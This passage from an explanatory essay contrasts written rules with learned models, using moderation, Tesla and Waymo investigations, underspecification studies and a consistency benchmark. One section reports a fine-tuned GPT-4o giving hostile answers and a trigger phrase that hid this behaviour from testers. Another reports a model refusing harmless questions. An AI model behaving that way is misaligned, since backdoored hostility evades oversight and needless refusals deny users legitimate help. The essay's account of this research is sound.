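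| Model | Separate rules (about 16) | Exceptions and conditions (about 29) | Invented framework (about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

Small error rates add up over a long list, as they did with Salesforce's agents, so being right about each of 16 rules 94% of the time gives a score of only about 37%. But the 2.0% score for OpenAI's model corresponds to being right about each of 29 rules about 87% of the time, so exceptions also made it less accurate on each rule. It did much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time and picked out the relevant context. Many of the policies were longer than OpenAI recommends. LLMs also wrote the rules and the answer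 key, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the key.

### Judgements that resist wording

Some decisions are hard to describe in any policy. For example, a slur may be an insult when an outsider uses it, but members of the group it targets sometimes use it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight LLM-based systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. No system reliably agreed with these labellers. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions, so a moderator who read only the explanations might think the definitions had worked.

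*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that LLMs learn from past language rather than from how a community talks now. Examples can convey some of what a definition leaves out. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its models that read a written policy.

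*Case as Judge* proposes replacing the policy with precedents. The system finds past cases similar to a new post and takes a vote of their labels. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases, and they can see which cases decided a verdict. But the system uses learned models to measure similarity, so staff may not be able to foresee which precedents will apply.

Policy-reading models are also too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI has used small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal tool reviews. If a classifier misses a harmful post, the tool never applies the policy to it, however well the policy is written.

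### Declining or answering wrongly

A system that can't answer a question properly can refuse or give an answer that looks right. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) compares three designs for a system that answered sales staff's questions about company data. Wu led the project at Apple between 2021 and 2024, and the main version ran for about two years.

In that version, a language model helped with the conversation, while fixed code produced the figures, much as in Salesforce's Agentforce. The code matched each request to one of a few thousand question templates. It showed the user the exact question it would answer and, once the user agreed, turned that question into a database query. If no template fitted, it did not answer the request and instead suggested questions it could answer.

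A manager might ask for sales at premium stores and authorised stores when some stores are both. Premium stores sold 300 phones and authorised stores sold 500, but both figures include the same 100 phones, sold by stores in both groups. Adding the figures gives 800, but the stores sold 700. Wu's rule-based version prompted the user to choose one group at a time. A model that writes its own query might return 800, and the manager would have no reason to doubt it.

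Wu's team also trained an LLM to write the queries directly, on tens of thousands of examples that the rule-based version had produced. The model handled common questions well enough to be useful, but nothing distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones, so the team never deployed it.

Wu gives no accuracy figures for any of the designs. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal. Suppose the rules answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and refuse the other 30, while the learned model answers 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. The rules are better if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a refusal. That may be true for a manager who can't check the query, but not for an analyst who reads every query before using the result.

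The rule-based version could also be wrong, because an incorrect template would give everyone who asked that question the same wrong figure, as happened on a much larger scale with Robodebt. The company eventually moved to a more general design, an LLM agent that looks up names and dates and then writes a database query. Wu stresses that the database still does the arithmetic and that staff can trace the agent's steps, but says this agent too fails by giving fluent wrong answers. Wu also acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that users notice refusals more often than wrong answers.

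### Looking rules up or learning them

Companies that use ServiceNow's business software add their own rules to it, such as one that alerts a manager whenever a ticket becomes urgent. One change can trigger a chain of others, and the rules differ between companies. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), Nair, Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow and the research institute Mila asked whether an LLM predicts the effects of a change better by learning them in advance or by looking up the current rules.

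The training examples for three open models came from a collection of 27,243 recorded changes across 64 simulated companies. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of all distinct changes, predicted or real. If a model predicts four changes, gets three right and misses one real change, it scores 3/5, or 60 out of 100.

On companies like those in training, two of the trained models scored 91.6 and 82.0. On new configurations with unfamiliar tables, they fell to about 41 and 40. The researchers included the relevant rules in the prompt both times, so missing rules can't explain the drop. They then tested models on the new configurations without giving them the rules, and let some look the rules up:

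| Model | No rules | Looks up the rules | Relevant rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, trained on the examples | 9.7 | 28.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, trained on the examples | 10.6 | 21.5 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, trained on the examples | 12.2 | 12.5 | 41.3 |

Looking up the rules roughly tripled the scores of GPT-5 and Claude. The other three scored around 10 to 12 when trained without access to the current rules. Gemma gained almost nothing from looking rules up, and the researchers found that models of its size were often unreliable at searching for them. A trained model that was also given the relevant rules scored highest.

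An agent can look up rules only if it has permission to read them, and the study covers only ServiceNow's own platform. Even when the models were given every relevant rule, the best score was 50.9. They struggled to predict the rules' combined effect, especially when it depended on the order in which the software ran the rules. The researchers established the test's correct answers by making each change in an isolated copy of the system and recording what happened. A company that needs to be sure what a change will do can do the same.

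## What the shift means for safety

Testing a change in an isolated copy shows what happens only in the cases tested. Engineers of a rule-based system can often go further, because they start from a *specification* (a statement of what the software should do, such as the shop's 30-day refund limit) and can check the code against it. The specification may be wrong, like Robodebt's averaging rule, or old code may be running where nobody expects it, as at Knight Capital. Even then, an investigator has a text to compare with what happened.

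Engineers who build a learned model specify much less of its behavior. They choose the training data and a goal, run the training, and test the result. The goal for the shop's complaint model was to bring its probabilities close to the labels staff had given. The goal included no rules for thanks, sarcasm or late parcels. Training determined how the model would treat them, and the shop could find out only by testing.

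A test covers very few of the inputs a model may receive. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, and the shop might test 5,000. Its refund rule also handles countless possible orders, but the answer depends on a single number, so one line of code and two tests, one on each side of the limit, cover them all. A good test score for the complaint model carries over to other messages only if they resemble the tested ones in every respect that affects the model's output, and the engineers may not know what those respects are.

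### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose "still" and "waiting" had always appeared together in the shop's labelled messages. The data could then determine only the sum of their weights, which was 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.0 in the first model. A second model with a weight of 2.0 for "still" and 0 for "waiting" would give every labelled message the same score, so no test on messages that contain both words could distinguish the two models. But if a customer writes "Waiting for my parcel since Monday", the first model computes −1.0 + 1.1 = +0.1 and flags the message, while the second computes −1.0 and does not flag it.

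In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Statisticians already knew that one dataset can support many equally good models. The new finding was how differently such models can behave in practical image, medical and language systems once the data change.

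The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network on the same ImageNet photos with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, which is the number that determines the training program's random choices. They also took a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. Then they tested all the copies on ordinary photos and on deliberately degraded ones. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how far the copies' results typically are from their average.

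| Test photos | 50 copies of the standard network | 30 copies of the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |

The copies performed nearly identically on ordinary photos. On pixelated ones, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much among copies of the standard network, so one copy might get 15% right and another 24%. A copy's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on the degraded ones. The larger network was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed much more on pixelated photos and those with changed contrast than on ordinary ones.

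Models with similar average accuracy can still disagree on individual photos. Two copies of the standard network had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photos but gave different answers for 16% of them. On a set of photos that show familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%.

One of the medical tests involved a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. It is meant to help clinics that are short of doctors, which may use various cameras. The researchers trained ten copies on photos from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy varied more from copy to copy on the new camera than on the standard test. The researchers also compared the risk that two of the copies predicted with how often patients actually had the disease. Both were almost equally well calibrated for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth, so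 a clinic with that camera would have got a better or worse model by chance.

This fault differs from the asthma rule in the pneumonia records, which raised a model's score, so every well-trained copy would have shared it. When a model is underspecified, one of the fifty copies may be sound, but the ordinary test cannot identify it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests* for each behaviour the application needs, and suggest that choosing a model this way need not lower its accuracy on the ordinary test. However, somebody first has to think of testing a fifth camera, and people who write rules have the same difficulty when they try to list the cases their software will have to handle.

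### Looking inside the model for its rule

Even when two models have the same test score, their internal workings might reveal how each will treat unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with a task so simple that they knew the possible rules in advance.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules would get every training example right. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened. The researchers left out of the training data every string on which these two rules disagree. A third rule, looking only at the first bracket, would fail on many training examples.

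| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First bracket only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `((()` | Training | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(` | New | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))((` | New | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on. Each network then classified 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in the wrong order. Of the networks, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule does, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, close to what the nesting rule does. Another 18 judged by the first bracket, and the rest fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training examples could shift a network's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

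The 18 networks that classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket are the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests. They scored 99% on familiar strings, so they cannot have used that shortcut there. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks picked it up early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kind of string they were training on. The ordinary test did not reveal that the shortcut was still there.

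When some of the networks processed familiar strings, part of their attention mechanism separated the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from all the others. The nesting rule needs this information. Among 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with this pattern rejected most of the new strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had the pattern. The pattern was therefore good evidence that a network followed the nesting rule, but its absence was only weak evidence that a network didn't.

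When the researchers had already seen other networks trained with the same settings, such as the number of layers, those settings gave better forecasts than the attention pattern. Given one network that followed the nesting rule and one that did not, forecasts based on the settings ranked them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the attention pattern. For networks with unfamiliar settings, accuracy fell to 54% using the settings, barely better than chance, and to 73% using the attention pattern. Looking inside a network was therefore most useful when the researchers had not seen others trained the same way.

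The attention pattern was less useful as a guide to repairs. When the researchers flattened the attention so that it treated all positions alike, some networks followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Others, which had a different version of the pattern, followed it more often. Although the pattern predicted that these networks would follow the rule, it made them follow it less often, so an engineer who removed the pattern to get rid of the behaviour would have strengthened the behaviour.

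The experiment was very different from work on a commercial model. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of tiny networks and knew which rules to look for. They found a similar link in 79 larger networks that turned English sentences into questions, though the internal pattern gave more false alarms in those networks. A firm usually has one very large model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

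### Tesla's driving network

A car that behaves unexpectedly on an unfamiliar road can kill someone. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires an attentive driver. In 2024 the company said that a single neural network, trained on video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. An engineer investigating why the old software had entered a junction could look up the code for traffic lights. The network has no such code, so engineers have to test it to find out how reliably it stops.

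In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main problems: running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. Some cars appeared to stop fully at a red light and then drive on while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

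The driver is responsible for what the car does, so NHTSA is concentrating on whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver enough time to step in. This kind of supervision depends on predictability. A driver who knows that a system handles sharp bends badly can take over before each bend, but a driver whose car has stopped correctly at 500 red lights has little reason to expect trouble at the next one.

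NHTSA is separately investigating FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. FSD relies entirely on cameras and has a function that is supposed to detect when their view is impaired. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the function did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that an update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

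| Date of action | Subject | Vehicles covered | Reports at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Traffic violations with FSD on | About 2.9 million | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes; 23 people injured, none killed |
| March 2026 | FSD in poor visibility | About 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 death |
| September 2026 | How Tesla certified the Cybercab, its robotaxi | About 1,000 | None listed |
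| October 2026 | Alleged speeding by Tesla robotaxis in school zones | About 1,000 | 4 reports, no crashes |

These are counts of reports, so dividing them by the number of cars does not give an error rate. By December 2025, NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports in the traffic violation case, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*. Tesla (2026) asked for more time in January because staff still had to check 8,313 records by hand, many of them probably irrelevant. In the visibility case, the regulator suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Calculating an error rate also requires the distance driven with FSD on, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly figures.

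The reports also do not show that replacing code with a network caused the crashes. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened in November 2023, before Tesla announced the change. That investigation is mainly about cameras and warnings, and a hand-written program would also struggle to avoid a car its cameras could not see. The traffic violation case covers both current and older versions of FSD. To isolate the effect of the network, someone would have to compare the old and new software in the same cars on similar roads.

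Early reports of individual crashes can also mislead. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car was said to be using driver assistance, and that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that federal investigators found the following month that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system.

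The public has no such finding for other crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two cases in which Teslas with driver assistance on were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla had blacked out the reasons in the public records. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in similarly redacted files. The files do not always show whether a car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

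The regulator is trying to get some of the information a specification would have provided. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which poor-visibility conditions FSD can recognise, which it can't, and how long it takes to warn the driver. It also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents, and requested comparisons between software versions. The answers may show how FSD performs in the fog and glare that Tesla has tested, but they will be less informative about conditions that nobody has tested.

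### Waymo's separate checks

Waymo, an Alphabet company like Google, operates driverless robotaxis. Its cars also rely on learned models, but in 2025 the company described separate software on the car that checks the path the main model generates. Besides cameras, the cars have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

A hand-written rule could use basic physics to check the path a neural network proposes for a car. A car travelling at *v* metres per second that brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. The rule could reject any path that brings the car closer than this to a stationary object without slowing down. It would work regardless of why the network proposed the path, and an engineer could test it without understanding the network.

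The rule depends on the car detecting the object. If fog hides a stopped lorry from every sensor, the network and the check will both treat the road as clear. Using several kinds of sensor makes this less likely, because fog that blinds a camera affects radar much less. A check also covers only what its designers thought to include. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, which a car can do without coming near any obstacle.

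The two companies' records can't show which design is safer, because Tesla's figures come mostly from cars with a human ready to take over, on all sorts of roads, and Waymo's come from driverless cars in selected cities. Tesla is now removing the human safeguard from some of its vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. The school zone allegations also concern cars driving themselves. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) says the regulator opened that case to decide whether to grant a petition that included three links to video footage.

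### When one right answer is not enough

A driving network has one task, but developers of general-purpose models can't list all the tasks people will give the models. They therefore test samples of many tasks, and usually report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often models are right on every try.

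The exam has 544 questions that most people can answer, in 136 groups of four. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, colours or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that it would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

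| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five highest-scoring models averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which covers 16 tries rather than one. Small differences on one try become large ones over 16. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 over 16, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

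If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions. Given four tries at the same question, it was right at least once 97.9% of the time and right every time 97.5% of the time, so its four answers were nearly always all right or all wrong. Making such a model more repeatable would barely help. Across all 18 models in the study, though, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries and half from answers that varied.

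Consistent errors would be easier to manage if people could predict where they will occur. A model's answers to similar questions were a poor guide. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four similar questions, it usually got the other three right. How hard people found a question didn't help either. The models did slightly worse on questions that all four human testers had solved (89% right) than on those that one tester had missed (93%). People found logical deduction hardest, but the models almost always got it right and had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

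About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Extra reasoning did little for such questions. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low reduced its 16-answer score by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a detail the researchers had changed.

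The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in daily use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed. It also does not prove that people are more consistent, because human testers answered only one question from each group, once each. They were right 91% of the time. Still, a firm that has a model read thousands of similar forms needs the stricter measure, since a high score on single questions can hide a type of form that the model gets wrong every time.

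### Training that spreads too far or not far enough

Engineers usually correct bad behaviour in a general-purpose model with more training, and they cannot fully control how far the effect spreads. A change to a hand-written rule can be limited to messages that contain certain words. A training example shows the model what to do in one case, but it can also change what the model does in other cases, and the model's weights determine which ones.

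In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of the answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had evidently learned something broader than how to write insecure code, and what it learned depended on the context of the examples.

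A further experiment shows how such a change could escape testing. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers to other questions only when they included that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen normal behavior.

Other researchers soon produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and in much smaller models. A team at OpenAI found an internal pattern linked to the bad behaviour, and reversed the behaviour by training on a few hundred good examples. So the damage can sometimes be repaired once someone notices it. These experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they do not show how often ordinary training has such side effects.

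Training can also have too narrow an effect. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that the company's attempts to shape the character of its model Claude often work in only some kinds of situation. A developer might train a model to admit uncertainty and find that it does so on medical questions but still answers legal questions with unwarranted confidence. Because bad examples in one area can also change answers everywhere, engineers have to test for both effects, on questions close to the training data and far from it.

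### When a measured error rate is enough

Written rules are not necessarily safer overall. A rule list that never flags the late parcel is predictable, but it fails every customer who writes about one. Ant's payment model found four times as much fraud as the older decision trees while flagging the same number of payments. In a comparison published in 2025, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. A regulator that insisted on being able to read every decision in advance might keep such cars off the road and leave more people hurt.

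People also rely on many things they can't predict case by case. An insurer can't know which houses will burn down this year, but it can estimate how many. Learned models suit this approach because firms can test them on large samples. If a model makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate is very likely between 0.94% and 1.06%. For a spam filter or a photo search, where each mistake is small and users can correct it, an estimate this precise is usually all a firm needs, provided it keeps measuring as the data change.

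The calculation changes if some mistakes are far worse than others. Suppose a firm makes a million decisions a year, and an ordinary error costs $10. Its written rules make 1,000 such errors and a learned model makes 100, so the model saves $9,000. But the model could also, very rarely, make a $1 million error that the rules prevent. The model is worth using only if it makes this error less than once in about 111 million decisions.

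A test on 100,000 cases would easily show that the model makes fewer ordinary errors, about 10 against 100 for the rules, but it would be almost useless for measuring serious ones. By the calculation that applied to Google's blocked photo label, the firm would need about 333 million decisions without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough. A large platform may reach that number within days, though its customers will have borne the risk by then, and a hospital will never reach it.

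Human drivers in the United States cause somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were enough to establish a large reduction in serious injuries, which are more common, but not to measure deaths with any precision. After each major software change, it is also unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence.

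An average can also mislead if many copies of a model fail together. When a human driver misjudges a junction, other drivers usually don't make the same mistake at the same moment. Millions of cars with the same software might, which is one reason to take the repeated incidents in Joppa more seriously than their number alone would justify. Similarly, once thieves discover a kind of payment that a fraud model always accepts, they will use it repeatedly, and the error rate measured before the discovery will no longer apply. On the other hand, a single update can correct every copy of a model, which isn't possible with human drivers.

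When a rare error would be that harmful, a firm can use a learned model for most of the work and a hand-written rule to block the worst outcome. The shop does this by having ordinary code decide whether to issue a refund, and Google did it by blocking the photo label. The firm does not need to estimate how often the model would make the mistake, but the rule protects only against harms that someone has thought of and that the software can detect.
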